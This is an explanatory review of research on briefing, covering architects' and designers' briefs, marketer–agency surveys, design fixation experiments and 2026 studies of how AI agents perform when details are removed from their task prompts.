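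The Stint comes closest to solving the original problem, because the client pays for finding out what the job is. But only one of the consultants actively marketed it, and it suits clients who already have experience with design. One consultant thought the Starter sometimes produced superficial results because it was so short.

A user can get something like a Stint from an agent at any time by asking for an hour of research and rough options before settling the task. The consultants' checklists might also work for briefing agents. A workshop with every department might be even more useful to a manager who would otherwise write the prompt alone.

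Most of the nine consultants in the second round recognised their own practices in the diagrams. This makes it less likely that Park-Lee and Person misunderstood them, but it does not show that the practices work. Park-Lee and Person would like researchers to observe these early meetings directly, but the meetings are confidential and few lead to a project.

### Long briefs that still leave things out

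Architects often receive much longer briefs than graphic designers do, but they aren't much happier with them. *Architects about briefing* (Bogers, van Meel and van der Voordt, 2008) draws on interviews with 18 Dutch architects, six exploratory interviews with clients, architects and consultants, and a workshop with briefing experts. Many of the architects said that briefs are too long and too detailed, and not always clear, consistent or complete.

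These complaints are compatible, because a client can easily fill pages with floor areas and technical standards and never mention which matter most. *Client briefing issues and problems for requirement elicitation and validation* (Çalışkan and Pekeriçli, 2023) summarises the remedies that Bogers proposed. The client should let the architect comment on the brief and have somebody check it for consistency and completeness. The brief should make clear the priorities and the status of each requirement, concentrate on what is unusual about the project, and cover qualities as well as quantities.

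Nearly all of that advice also applies to writing prompts. A line about wipe-clean seats is more useful than a page about waiting rooms in general. It also helps to say how firm each requirement is, because an agent told only "24 seats" cannot tell whether 23 would be unacceptable or fine if it made room for a children's corner.

Çalışkan and Pekeriçli also ran their own survey of architects in Türkiye in the summer of 2021. Of the 106 people who opened it, only 24 completed it, and 20 of the 24 worked in Ankara, so the percentages mean little. Their interviews with 11 architects, also in Ankara, are more informative. The interviewees were owners or partners of design firms and had more than 20 years' experience on average. About half had also answered the survey.

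In roughly a quarter of the interviewed architects' projects, the client supplied the requirements before work began. In another 39%, the architect drew them out and checked them with the client. In 34%, the client supplied no requirements, and the architect used a design proposal to establish them. The architects reported these shares themselves, but even if the figures are somewhat inaccurate, most of these projects began without a complete brief.

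The survey respondents thought it very important to check requirements with the client before designing, but in practice they relied heavily on design proposals to check them. Çalışkan and Pekeriçli suspect that this is because of the clients. One interviewee argued that even clients who have supplied written requirements should approve them through a proposal, because they lack the technical knowledge to judge a written list against a design. If that is right, a client's signature on a brief is weak evidence that the brief describes what they want. Another interviewee, an architect, said that members of the firm had to condense specifications of hundreds of pages into a shorter brief before they could start, but still considered it an advantage to have the specifications.

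Similar complaints come from Hong Kong. In *A critical investigation of the briefing process in Hong Kong's construction industry*, Shen and Chung (2006) concluded from focus groups and interviews that the industry identified clients' requirements poorly, got too little input from clients and other stakeholders, and spent too little time on briefing.

### What marketers and agencies think of the same kind of brief

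A 2021 advertising survey asked clients and agencies the same questions, which most of the interview studies did not do. The strategists Matt Davies and Pieter-Paul von Weiler, founders of the BetterBriefs project, had the research firm Flood + Partners survey 944 marketers and 786 agency staff. Campaign Canada reported many of the results, and the IPA, the British trade body for advertising agencies, published more in *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted* (2021).

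| Respondents who agreed | Marketers | Agency staff |
|---|---|---|
| Marketers write good briefs | 80% | 10% |
| The briefs give clear strategic direction | 78% | 5% |
| The briefs use clear and concise language | 83% | 7% |
| The last three briefs were not good enough | 31% | 75% |
| Briefs are difficult to write | 82% | 83% |
| Marketers re-brief too often | 69% | 73% |

Clients and agencies agree that briefs are hard to write and that clients change them too often, but they disagree about whether the briefs are good. When asked to pick words to describe a typical brief, agency staff most often chose "unfocused" (83%) and "unclear" (79%). Swift reports in *Marketers and agencies at odds over ‘shoddy’ and ‘dull’ briefs* that the highest-ranked positive word, "useful", came sixth with 37%.

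Agencies have a motive to blame the brief when their work disappoints, and von Weiler himself acknowledged that some of them may have failed to understand good strategy, so it is hard to say which side is right about strategy. Agencies are better placed to judge the language, because they are the ones who have to understand it. Only 7% of them find the briefs clear and concise, so it hardly matters that 83% of the people who write the briefs do.

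Inexperience probably doesn't explain why briefs are unclear. LBB's *New Better Briefing Best Practice Guide to Address Industry Shortcomings* (2022) reported British figures from 508 respondents, in which 72% of the marketers responsible for briefs had more than ten years' experience. Yet only 6% of British agencies were clear about the strategic direction in the briefs they received, and a third of the marketers admitted that their own briefs left the target audience unclear.

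Internal politics may be part of the problem. *The $200bn black hole* (McIntyre and Coyne, 2021) quotes a British marketer who is ashamed to send out briefs because they "get re-written by committee" until every senior colleague's subject is included. Half of the marketers said the wrong people sign off briefs. A brief rewritten this way is longer and worse than the original, much like the ones the Dutch architects complained about. "The client" in these surveys is also often several people who want different things, so a clarifying question to one of them would reveal only that person's view.

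### Working out the strategy by looking at drafts

Six in ten of the marketers admitted using the creative process to clarify their strategy, and nine in ten admitted changing the brief after giving it to the agency. These two findings matter more for the theory of briefing than the headline gap does.

Davies and von Weiler treat this as a failure. They want marketers to settle the strategy first. Otherwise, an agency may produce three campaigns just to help the client discover what the client is selling. Most of that work is wasted, and agencies often bear the cost of extra rounds themselves. Davies recalled a listed company whose entire brief was one sentence in a Word document.

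Rittel and Webber would have expected something like this, however, because they argued that people come to understand some problems only by considering solutions. The Turkish architects routinely use proposals to find out requirements in this way, and the Finnish Stint sets a price for it. Presumably some of the 60% were lazy and others had not yet formed their requirements, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

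Whether using drafts to clarify a half-formed idea is a fault depends a lot on who pays for them. An AI agent's user pays for the drafts, and they cost little, so using a few this way is often sensible, as long as the user has time to review them.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey's sponsors had an interest in the result. BetterBriefs (2025) describes itself as an advisory and training company that helps marketers improve their briefs, and both founders come from agencies. When McEleny (2021) asked them for remedies in *Research reveals major gap between client and agency perception of briefing process*, they suggested an honest conversation and investment in training. This doesn't make the survey answers false, but it is a reason to look at how the sponsors collected them.

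McIntyre and Coyne report that the marketing professor Mark Ritson, a well-known critic of marketers' briefs, helped get people to answer the survey in return for access to the results. People who responded because Ritson told them about it may well think worse of briefs than their colleagues do.

The two groups were also judging different documents, since marketers rated their own briefs and agency staff rated briefs from their clients in general. An agency planner with ten clients, three of whom write bad briefs, might well deny that marketers write good briefs even though the other seven write decent ones. The gap also depends on the wording of the question. It is 70 percentage points when the question is about good briefs in general but only 44 when it is about the last three. Among marketers, 80% said they write good briefs and 31% said their last three were not good enough, so at least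 one in ten must have said both, assuming that everybody answered both questions.

The most quoted figure is the weakest because it is a guess. Respondents estimated that, on average, 33% of marketing budgets is wasted on poor briefs and misdirected work. Marketers said 30% and agencies 37%. Davies thought these estimates were close enough to take seriously, but two groups can agree without either having measured anything. Nobody compared the results of well-briefed and badly briefed campaigns. The "$200 billion" in McIntyre and Coyne's title comes from applying the 33% estimate to worldwide advertising spending of about $600 billion.

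A newer pair of figures, 79% and 6%, could be a regional breakdown of older data, so it should not count as a second worldwide result. Marketing-Interactive's *79% marketers feel good about writing briefs, only 6% of agencies agree* (2025) attributes the figures to that year's BetterIdeas study, a survey of 1,034 marketers, agency staff and in-house teams. But most of the article's other figures on briefs are identical to those from 2021, including the 78% and 5% for strategic direction, and it also discusses Asian marketers in particular. The IPA's summary of the 2025 study, *Global study highlights issues obstructing the development of creative ideas*, lists findings about how people judge ideas but none about whether briefs are good. The Australian Marketing Institute's *‘Almost a guarantee for setting money on fire’* (2025) dates the 80% and 10% to 2021 and gives no newer equivalent.

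Better support comes from a study by the ANA, the American advertisers' association, which represents clients. According to LBB's *Clear Creative Briefs Are No1 Enabler of Effective Creative* (2025), client and agency judges in the study both rated poor briefs as the biggest obstacle to effective creative work. So clients also think bad briefs are a serious problem, but they disagree with agencies about whether their own briefs are bad.

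A study would settle the matter if it asked a client and a designer about the same project and compared both accounts with the brief. Few studies have come close. *Resource integration for co-creation between marketing agencies and clients* is one that has, with nine case studies based on interviews with clients and members of their agency teams. However, it examines what each side brings to the work, such as skills and knowledge, rather than how well the brief matched what the client wanted.

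Vafeas's *Client–Agency Briefing* notes that few studies take the client's point of view, and sets out to explore the competing demands on clients during briefing. According to his summary, *Successful Client-Agency Briefing*, the clients he interviewed knew about the agencies' frustration and wanted to help, though he adds that not all clients are so enlightened. These clients differ from the marketers who have no idea that anything is wrong, but the findings may still be compatible with the survey, since a marketer can know that agencies complain about briefs and assume the complaints are about other marketers' briefs.

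All of these studies rely on what people say about briefing. Designers may remember the projects where they changed the client's mind better than the ones where they followed instructions. Researchers can check these accounts against recordings of designers at work, but interviews and surveys are still the better way to find out what clients believe about their own briefs.

### Clients who think they have been clear

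The most useful finding for anyone who gives work to AI agents is that clients overrate the clarity of their own briefs. The survey probably exaggerates how much, but only a very large bias could account for the whole gap between 83% and 7%.

In McEleny's account, the founders' explanation is that agencies fail to point out what is missing or unclear, so marketers keep assuming that nothing is. Swift reports the founders' view that agencies are too often afraid to be honest with the people who pay them. The founders gave no figure for how many agencies keep quiet, so this explanation rests on their judgement. It does fit the interviews. Paton and Dorst's designers generally complied when a client wanted the given problem solved, and the Finnish consultants had good reason not to annoy a client who had not yet signed.

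An AI agent has no account to lose, but many agents act on a vague request without asking questions, which leaves the user just as uninformed. In one way the user is worse off, because a frustrated agency may at least look unhappy in a meeting. The clinic's manager would receive a neat plan with no sign that the agent had guessed at half of it.

A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is complete. If the agent asks the manager whether there is anything else it should know, the manager will probably answer sincerely that there isn't. The agent would do better to say what it has understood and assumed, as some designers do when they restate a client's view of the problem. "I have assumed that fabric seats are acceptable" gives the manager something specific to contradict. This works for unstated requirements, but neither it nor a direct question does much to correct mistaken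 ones.

Following the brief exactly may not satisfy the client either. In the 2025 study, only 15% of marketers and 23% of agency staff said their organisation always uses the brief when it evaluates ideas, and more than 80% of both groups said personal opinion has a big influence on decisions. An agent that checks its work only against the prompt may be using a standard that the client no longer has in mind when the work arrives.

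Von Weiler cites the drinks company Diageo as a client that does this well. When he worked at the agency Saatchi, Diageo spent two days teaching the agency's staff how it would brief them. If a brief later fell short, the agency could say it wasn't what Diageo had taught them to expect, which is much easier than telling a client that their brief is bad. A user can do something similar by listing in an agent's standing instructions what every task should include, such as the purpose, the budget and who has to approve the result, and telling the agent to point out anything missing before it starts.

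## What experiments and recorded meetings show about designers

Interviews show what designers remember about a project. To find out what designers do with a brief, researchers give the same brief to several of them and ask them to think aloud while they work. Some researchers change the brief, for example by adding a picture, and compare the results. Others film design teams at ordinary meetings.

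### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers a brief for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train. All nine worked in consultancies and had 5 to 20 years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to come up with a concept.

The brief outlined the problem and introduced the people and companies with a stake in it. Further facts were on information sheets, each covering one topic, such as an interview with the client or a survey of passengers. An experimenter sat nearby and handed over a sheet only when the designer asked about its topic. The sheets were sometimes vague or inconsistent, as real sources are.

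The designers took the same brief in very different directions. Some began by deciding whether the job called for a new design or a redesign. Others decided whether to put the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners first. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that would go beyond the assignment. He then remembered that trains already had toilets for waste, and was shocked to learn that they opened straight onto the rails. He made it a goal to change this too, started on a container that would suck in litter and compress it, and asked to talk to Dutch Railways about his interpretation.

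Another designer noticed after 20 minutes that the brief said "system", and concluded that he also had to design a way to get the litter off the train. Later he went back to the existing way of emptying the bins, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time.

Five design teachers, all practising designers, scored the concepts from 1 to 10. The designer who had noticed the word "system" got the highest overall score, 7.0. The one who had wanted a hole in the floor came next with 6.6, and had the top score for creativity. A third designer came second for creativity but last overall, so an unusual answer was not necessarily a good one. With only nine designers, we can't tell whether rethinking the brief made the two best concepts better. We also can't tell what the railway would have thought, because the judges were teachers looking at slides for 15 seconds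 at a time.

Thinking aloud is an imperfect record too. Lloyd, Lawson and Scott, in *Can concurrent verbalization reveal design cognition?*, argue that it is best at revealing a designer's short-term focus, and they ask whether having to talk changes how the designer works. The recordings are therefore better evidence of whether and when a designer changed the task than of why.

### How the problem and the solution change together

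Dorst and Cross describe what they saw as the "co-evolution" of problem and solution, borrowing a model from Maher and colleagues. In this model, the designer has a working idea of the problem and a working idea of the solution, and a change in either one can change the other. Their main example is what the designers did about newspapers:

1. The designer explores the problem and notices that several facts belong together. Newspapers make up 40% of what is in the bins, passengers leave some on the luggage racks, cleaners complain about collecting them, and the railway is considering recycling.
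2. These facts suggest part of a solution, which is to keep newspapers separate from other litter.
3. The designer works this out in more detail, for example as a rack on the side of the bin or on the end wall of the compartment.
4. The more detailed idea changes the problem. The designer stops asking how to get newspapers into a bin and out again, and starts asking where passengers should leave them.
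5. The designer checks the new version of the problem against earlier ideas, changes those ideas, and carries on until problem and solution fit each other.

A client could have included all four facts about newspapers in the brief. The requirement for a separate place to leave newspapers appears only when somebody combines those facts, and the details of the requirement depend on the solution, much as Rittel and Webber argued.

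All nine designers had the newspaper idea, and all nine thought it was original. In an earlier study, all 21 students who worked on the same assignment had the idea too. It therefore came largely from the information supplied, even though it felt like a flash of insight. A client who gives three designers the same background material may get three versions of one idea, each from a designer who believes nobody else will think of it. Running the same AI agent three times on one set of files probably carries a similar risk.

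Dorst and Cross fitted the model to what they had already observed, on one task, and they admit that the newspaper problem happened to turn into a solution very easily. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of team-based design practice, supports the general picture. It found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly and that the team leader often started them. But *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a literature review, found that researchers use the term for a range of distinct concepts.

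In *Design Cognition*, Cross (2001) reviews three decades of studies and finds that designers typically propose something before they have finished defining the problem. In Eastman's 1970 study, the earliest recorded think-aloud study of design, architects always came up with a design element before determining its qualities. Thomas and Carroll (1979) found that designers changed the goals and constraints even of problems they could have treated as well defined. This may surprise a client who thinks the brief is settled.

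### What experience changes

The experienced designers in the litter study asked more or less standard questions, such as what the company could manufacture and how much it could invest, and they seemed to expect certain answers. Dorst and Cross suggest that the designers were comparing the job with a "default project" in their heads and looking for surprises. The students in the earlier study instead tried to absorb all the information and then give it some structure.

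In *Discovering the design problem*, Lloyd and Scott (1994) recorded five engineering designers and concluded that experience is key to how a designer works. According to Cross's account of the study, the less experienced engineers relied more on deduction and the more experienced ones on generating ideas. Experience of the particular type of problem mattered most. Designers who had it tended to start from a possible solution instead of analysing the problem first. Lloyd and Scott later found something similar among architects, most of them senior students. Those who knew the type of problem had strong guiding themes.

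A designer who has done ten other waiting rooms might sketch a layout for the clinic's at the first meeting and include wipe-clean seats, meeting a need nobody had stated or asked about. But the designer might also assume that this clinic has the same problem as the last one, and a good first sketch would make that assumption harder to notice. The default project is useful only if the designer also looks for how this job differs from it.

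Gathering more information doesn't reliably help designers, but it seems to help those who know how to use it. Cross describes a study by Christiaans and Dorst in which some senior industrial design students collected a lot of information as a substitute for designing. The more successful students asked for less, used it immediately and set priorities early. Atman and colleagues found that first-year engineering students who spent a large share of their time defining the problem did not produce good designs. Senior students who paid more attention to setting up the problem, including gathering a wider range of information, tended to produce better designs.

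Cross also reports that designers readily change the goals but hang on to their main idea for as long as they can. Ullman and colleagues watched experienced mechanical engineers find major faults in their proposals and patch them instead of looking for something better. Cross adds that designers sometimes change the goals to avoid starting again. This complicates the idea that problem and solution evolve together, because a designer who tells the client that the brief needs to change may have understood the problem better or may be protecting a favourite idea. The client should ask what the designer found out that led to the change.

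Most of these findings come from studies of only a few people. Cross warns that studies of design activity often have one subject or very few, and that other researchers have usually not repeated them.

### What happens when the brief includes an example

Clients often attach a picture of something they like to a brief. In 1991, Jansson and Smith published experiments showing that this can backfire. *Using precedents in a design task*, a chapter of a design thesis, explains their method. Two groups received the same written problem, and one group also received a picture of an existing solution. Everyone had an hour to produce as many solutions as they liked. The experimenters listed the example's features in advance, then counted how many appeared in the participants' designs.

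The design problems in Jansson and Smith's experiments included a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Crilly and Cardoso (2017) recount in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* that the example designs had deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief. People who saw an example still tended to repeat its key features, even when told to avoid particular ones. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. Many of their participants were students, but they found it in professional engineers too.

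Expertise in design does not prevent fixation. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested participants in a workshop on how engineers think, most of whom taught or researched design. The participants had 45 minutes to come up with ways to shell peanuts in places without electricity, such as parts of Haiti and West Africa. Twelve saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but didn't separate out the nuts. The press was complicated, expensive to make and likely to damage the peanuts, which should have been obvious to people with graduate engineering degrees.

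The twelve people who saw the press produced fewer ideas on average than nine who saw no example. They also reused more of its features and proposed a larger share of petrol-powered machines. They were only partly aware of the press's influence. Another ten people saw the press along with a list of energy sources, some analogies and a description of what the device had to do. They copied less than the twelve, although with such small groups the evidence for this is weaker.

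Having fewer ideas doesn't necessarily mean being less imaginative. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, reanalysed three experiments. In two of them, people without an example had more ideas but described more of them only in words, while people who had seen a detailed drawing worked out their ideas in more detail. Adding detail takes time, which could explain part of the drop in the number of ideas, but not why people copied faults.

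Some apparent copying may also be coincidence, because an example often contains ideas that many people would have anyway. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* looks at this possibility with 16 mechanical engineering students. In the peanut experiment, people who never saw the press came up with some of its features, but less often than those who saw it.

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies and found that examples led people to produce more ideas related to the example and fewer kinds of idea, but also made the ideas more novel. *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others*, a University of Michigan report on tests of about 120 students, says that new engineers tend to stick to their own first idea even when given no example.

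Who receives the example may also matter. Purcell and Gero found fixation in mechanical engineers but not in industrial designers, who seemed to be "fixated on being different". The thesis chapter criticizes this result because Purcell and Gero counted only technical principles and functional details and ignored form and meaning, which are central to industrial design. Engineers who were shown an innovative example instead of a routine one produced new designs that used its underlying principle, which a client might well be happy with.

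For the clinic, a photograph of a pleasant waiting room may be the best way to explain "calm but not cold", but the designer may also copy the fabric chairs in it. Telling the designer not to copy the chairs may not be enough, since a similar instruction failed in Jansson and Smith's experiments. Explaining what is wrong with the chairs looks more promising. Linsey and colleagues cite an experiment by Chrysikou and Weisberg in which instructions of this kind cancelled the effect of the same examples. Teaching people about fixation can also help. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues did this with teams of master's students, who copied fewer features than the control group.

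The manager could also send several photographs, sorted into types. In the thesis experiment, industrial design students first drew a mobile phone from memory and then designed one for female executives. Half had photographs of existing phones grouped by type, and the other half had the same photographs in an unsorted stack. The grouped photographs made it easier for students to depart from the phone they had first imagined.

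Crilly and Cardoso criticise this line of research for its narrow range. Most experiments look at designers' first ideas for a physical product. Designers can also become fixated on one interpretation of the problem while they are still clarifying the task, but researchers have studied this much less. This early fixation is the bigger danger in the clinic's brief, where the sentence about the dated room could focus the designer's attention on decoration before anyone has attached a picture.

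### Specific and open-ended briefs in two Danish companies

In *Decoding design briefs*, Busch, Jensen and Barros (2023) rated each sentence and image in two real briefs on a four-point scale, from very abstract to directly measurable. They then interviewed the design manager who had written one brief and the founder of a consultancy that had received the other.

The first brief, from an interior design company, asked for a lamp. The manager wanted a "cousin" to an existing product, made of spun aluminium with a particular light source, and included four pictures of simple spun lamps. The brief also asked for a "new perspective", which it deliberately left vague. The company hired outside designers to get that perspective, and the manager hoped it would justify adding another lamp to a market that already had thousands.

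The second brief was for a loudspeaker. It was precise about the sound, the controls and the placement of the speakers, the areas the client knew about. For the appearance, it provided a board of pictures that had little to do with loudspeakers and suggested many different design directions. The consultancy had worked with this client for years and knew that the client's production methods and markets would rule out most of what the board suggested. The designers rarely looked at the board. They developed some concepts from it, which the client quickly rejected, as the designers had expected.

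The lamp brief was vague where the client wanted ideas, while parts of the loudspeaker brief were vague because the client had no clear idea. The two kinds of vagueness look much the same in a written brief. The loudspeaker client could not describe the right appearance but could reject a wrong one after seeing a concept. An executor new to this client would probably have taken the pictures at face value and wasted more time on them, but could have asked which of the pictured designs the client's factory could make.

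Busch and colleagues compared different products from unrelated companies, not two versions of the same brief, so they did not test whether specific wording leads to better work. They also heard about the lamp only from the client and about the loudspeaker only from the designer. The lamp's designer might have found the brief stifling. Still, the cases are a useful check on the fixation experiments, where a narrow range of ideas counts as a failure, because a client who already knows which lamp would complete a product range may want the designer's ideas to be narrow.

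### Questions that seek facts and questions that open possibilities

In *Asking Generative Design Questions*, Eris (2003) tried to classify the questions designers ask one another. He collected questions from design teams at an American car manufacturer, from four graduate students who built and raced a paper bicycle, and from 14 teams of three who had 90 minutes to make a device for measuring the length of body contours. Existing classifications did not cover 15.4% of the questions.

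Eris argues that this is because those classifications assume a question has a definite answer or set of answers, as "Why does the moon rise at night?" does. He calls such questions "deep reasoning questions" when the asker is looking for causes and explanations. Somebody who asks "How can one reach the moon?" wants as many possibilities as people can think of, and doesn't much mind yet whether they are true. Eris calls questions like this "generative design questions" and divides them into five types. The last column in the table applies each type to the waiting room.

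| Type | Example from Eris | A similar question about the waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal or negotiation | "How about attaching a wheel to the long LEGO piece?" | How about putting the children by the window? |
| Scenario creation | "What if the device was used on a child?" | What if a child is sick on one of the seats? |
| Ideation | "Are magnets useful in anyway?" | Could we do something with the blank wall? |
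| Method generation | "How can we keep the wheel from slipping?" | How can we keep patients from feeling forgotten? |
| Enablement | "What allows you to measure distance?" | What do we already have that could show waiting times? |

A question's type depends on what the asker expects as well as its wording. "What allows you to measure distance?" is a fact-seeking question if the asker thinks there is one known answer, and a generative one if the asker hopes for several.

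Scenario questions are especially useful for briefing because, as Eris notes, thinking through possible outcomes produces new requirements and refines old ones. The manager might never think to mention the ban on fabric, but would probably remember it on hearing about the sick child. The rule for deciding whether a question is worth asking depends on a list of possible readings of the brief. A generative question can add readings to that list, and a fact-seeking question can then settle which one is right.

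It is less clear that teams that ask more of these questions produce better designs. Eris cites research in which students who asked more deep reasoning questions during tutoring also learned more. In the 2003 paper, he only hypothesizes that both kinds of question are associated with better design performance. Even if they are, the questions may not be the cause, since a team that already understands the job well can probably ask better questions. Teammates also asked many of these questions of each other, and a busy client may be less willing to have an open-ended discussion.

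### A recorded meeting that went nowhere

In *Design Roulette*, McDonnell (2018) analyses one 110-minute meeting from a large set of recordings made at an international manufacturer. The company wanted product ideas for China. Three employees, whom McDonnell calls Ewan, Abby and Kenny, were planning the second of two workshops in which nine Chinese participants would develop ideas. The three colleagues knew each other well and had often worked together.

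The team planned to have workshop participants form imaginary companies and pitch products. Just under ten minutes into the meeting, Abby pointed out that the first workshop would end by asking people to imagine running a company, so there would be no companies to present at the start of the second. The team never resolved this. They moved on to seating and timings, which went smoothly, then returned to the problem. They spent more than half an hour on the difficulty of pitching an idea one doesn't believe in and on different ways of voting, but hardly discussed whether participants should vote at all.

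McDonnell explains the failure with Schön's idea of framing. The team had no settled view of what the second workshop would start from, so they had nothing to judge each suggestion against. They later moved the voting into the first workshop, and the project as a whole succeeded. However, McDonnell found little in the final plan that came from this meeting, apart from the timing of some easy tasks at the start. She also cautions that sharing a frame is not enough, because people can happily agree on the wrong approach.

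Near the end, as a quick experiment, Ewan asked the others what "eco" meant to them and concluded that they had "four fairly different perspectives" (a researcher was also in the room). Abby objected that the workshop participants would have spent a whole day discussing the topic first, so their views might be closer. She had a point about the workshop, but close colleagues on the same project had still understood the word differently.

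The team's clients, who worked in another department of the company and would use the workshop's results, were not at the meeting. They could have said whether they needed each participant's personal preferences or just a few well-developed ideas, which was part of the conflict the team was trying to resolve. No one from the railway was present either when nine designers redesigned its litter bins, although one designer asked to speak to someone there.

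The clinic's manager could easily copy Ewan's test by asking the receptionist, a doctor and the nurse what "calm" means before putting the word in a brief. If one says quiet, another says uncluttered and the third says nobody is shouting at the desk, the designer or agent needs to know which meaning the manager has in mind.

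## What happens when details are removed from an AI agent's task

The effect of a missing detail is easier to measure with an AI agent than with a human designer, because the agent can repeat a task without remembering earlier attempts. Researchers start with a task that has a full description and a known correct result. They remove or blur a detail, give the agent the altered description, and score its work against the known result. If the agent usually succeeds with the full description and fails with the altered one, the missing or blurred detail is very probably the reason.

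Several groups published experiments of this kind in 2026, on office work, research reports, software projects and system administration.

### One missing detail, then two

Pu and colleagues' method, LHAW, uses tasks from three existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents work with many different software tools; in TheAgentCompany, they do office work at a simulated software firm; and in SWE-Bench Pro, they fix faults in real programs. An AI model identified the details it could remove from each prompt and sorted them into four kinds. The last column shows how each kind applies to the clinic.

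| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example from Pu and colleagues | A similar gap at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", but for whom and how long? | "Sort out the waiting room" |
| Constraint | A limit, rule or method | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget | No figure for the furniture |
| Input | Where to find the material | "Use the latest dataset", with no location | Two floor plans, and no word on which is current |
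| Context | Background that insiders have | "Send the report to the team", but which team? | "Check it with the nurse", where there are three |

These categories classify details by their role in the task, whereas the terms unstated, tacit, unformed and mistaken classify requirements by what the client knows. Every detail that Pu and colleagues removed is an unstated requirement, because the original prompt included it.

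Not every removal matters. One prompt tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then put the results in a spreadsheet. The damaged version leaves out the calculation but still names both files and a column called "Total Earnings", so most people could work out the rest. Pu and colleagues therefore had agents attempt each damaged task several times, and classified the gaps by what happened:

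- A gap is *outcome-critical* if no attempt succeeds.
- It is *divergent* if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different results.
- It is *benign* if every attempt succeeds, which means that agents can reliably work out the missing detail.

They also discarded prompts that had become different but complete tasks. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age range, an agent that lists every user has followed the prompt exactly.

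This table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Full prompt | One detail removed | Two details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% |

The size of the drop depends partly on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that the top three models in the table could complete with the full prompt, which is why those models start at 100%. From the damaged versions, they picked 50 that were outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Models completed 14% or fewer of the outcome-critical tasks and at least 90% of the benign ones, so the average depends heavily on the mix. The last two columns also cover different tasks, 38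 with one detail removed and 62 with two, so a gap of a few points between them, like Gemini 3 Pro's, means little.

Tasks from TheAgentCompany give a better idea of how often a missing detail matters, because Pu and colleagues report the results from before they selected a mix of versions. Of 233 versions with missing details, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, only 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks. These figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary omission, because the researchers favoured details that looked important and hard to guess, and no model fully completed four of the 13 underlying tasks even with the whole prompt.

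Agents coped with some kinds of gap better than others. On MCP-Atlas, they completed 75% to 92% of tasks that lacked context, compared with 31% to 49% for the other three kinds, although only 12 tasks lacked context. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did worst when the goal was missing, completing 57% to 64% of tasks, compared with 78% to 91% when an input was missing. This is presumably because an agent can search a program for the right file, but often nothing in the program shows what the user wants from it. At the clinic, an agent with access to the shared drive could probably identify the current floor plan, but it might not find out what the manager would count as success.

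### Vague wording can be worse than none

Pu and colleagues also tried three ways of removing a detail. In one of their tasks, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, and the instructions include the exact colour code. They could delete the colour, or replace it with a vague phrase ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic one ("an appropriate color").

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase did the most harm. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when the detail was deleted, 27.5% when it was replaced with a generic phrase and 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas an omission may be easier to recognise. Some of their deletions are easy to spot. For example, without the word "centered", the spreadsheet prompt reads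 "make sure all cell values are in their cells", which looks like a mistake.

This comparison covers a single model, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. If the result holds up, the polite filler in many briefs is a risk. "Suitable seating" gives an agent no information about fabric, yet it sounds as though somebody has already dealt with the seating. A manager who hasn't chosen the seats would probably do better to write "we have not decided on seats".

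The models in these experiments date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may fill in more of the missing details. When agents could ask a simulated user questions, they recovered a good part of the performance they had lost on MCP-Atlas.

### Research reports that answer a different question

Tests can show that a program is wrong, but a wrong answer to a vague research question can look perfectly good. Deep research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied which details people leave out when they use these agents and how leaving them out affects the reports.

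They began with three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, who used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. If a report wasn't what they expected, they rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. The agent could not hold a conversation, so each new question had to stand on its own. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first had lacked:

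- In 45% of the 176 pairs, the first question lacked *scope*, such as a period, place or population.
- In 37%, it lacked precise *terminology*.
- In 33%, it lacked *preferences* about the answer, such as criteria or a comparison the researcher wanted.

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one of these. The percentages cover only questions that had already disappointed somebody, so they do not show how often a first question is good enough. They also come from only three people.

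Wen and colleagues then had an AI model remove the same three kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks. To check whether the results looked natural, they applied the same rewriting to the researchers' final questions and asked another model to distinguish the rewritten versions from the real first questions. The second model was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, barely better than guessing. Two researchers on the project also checked the benchmark questions by hand and corrected some of them.

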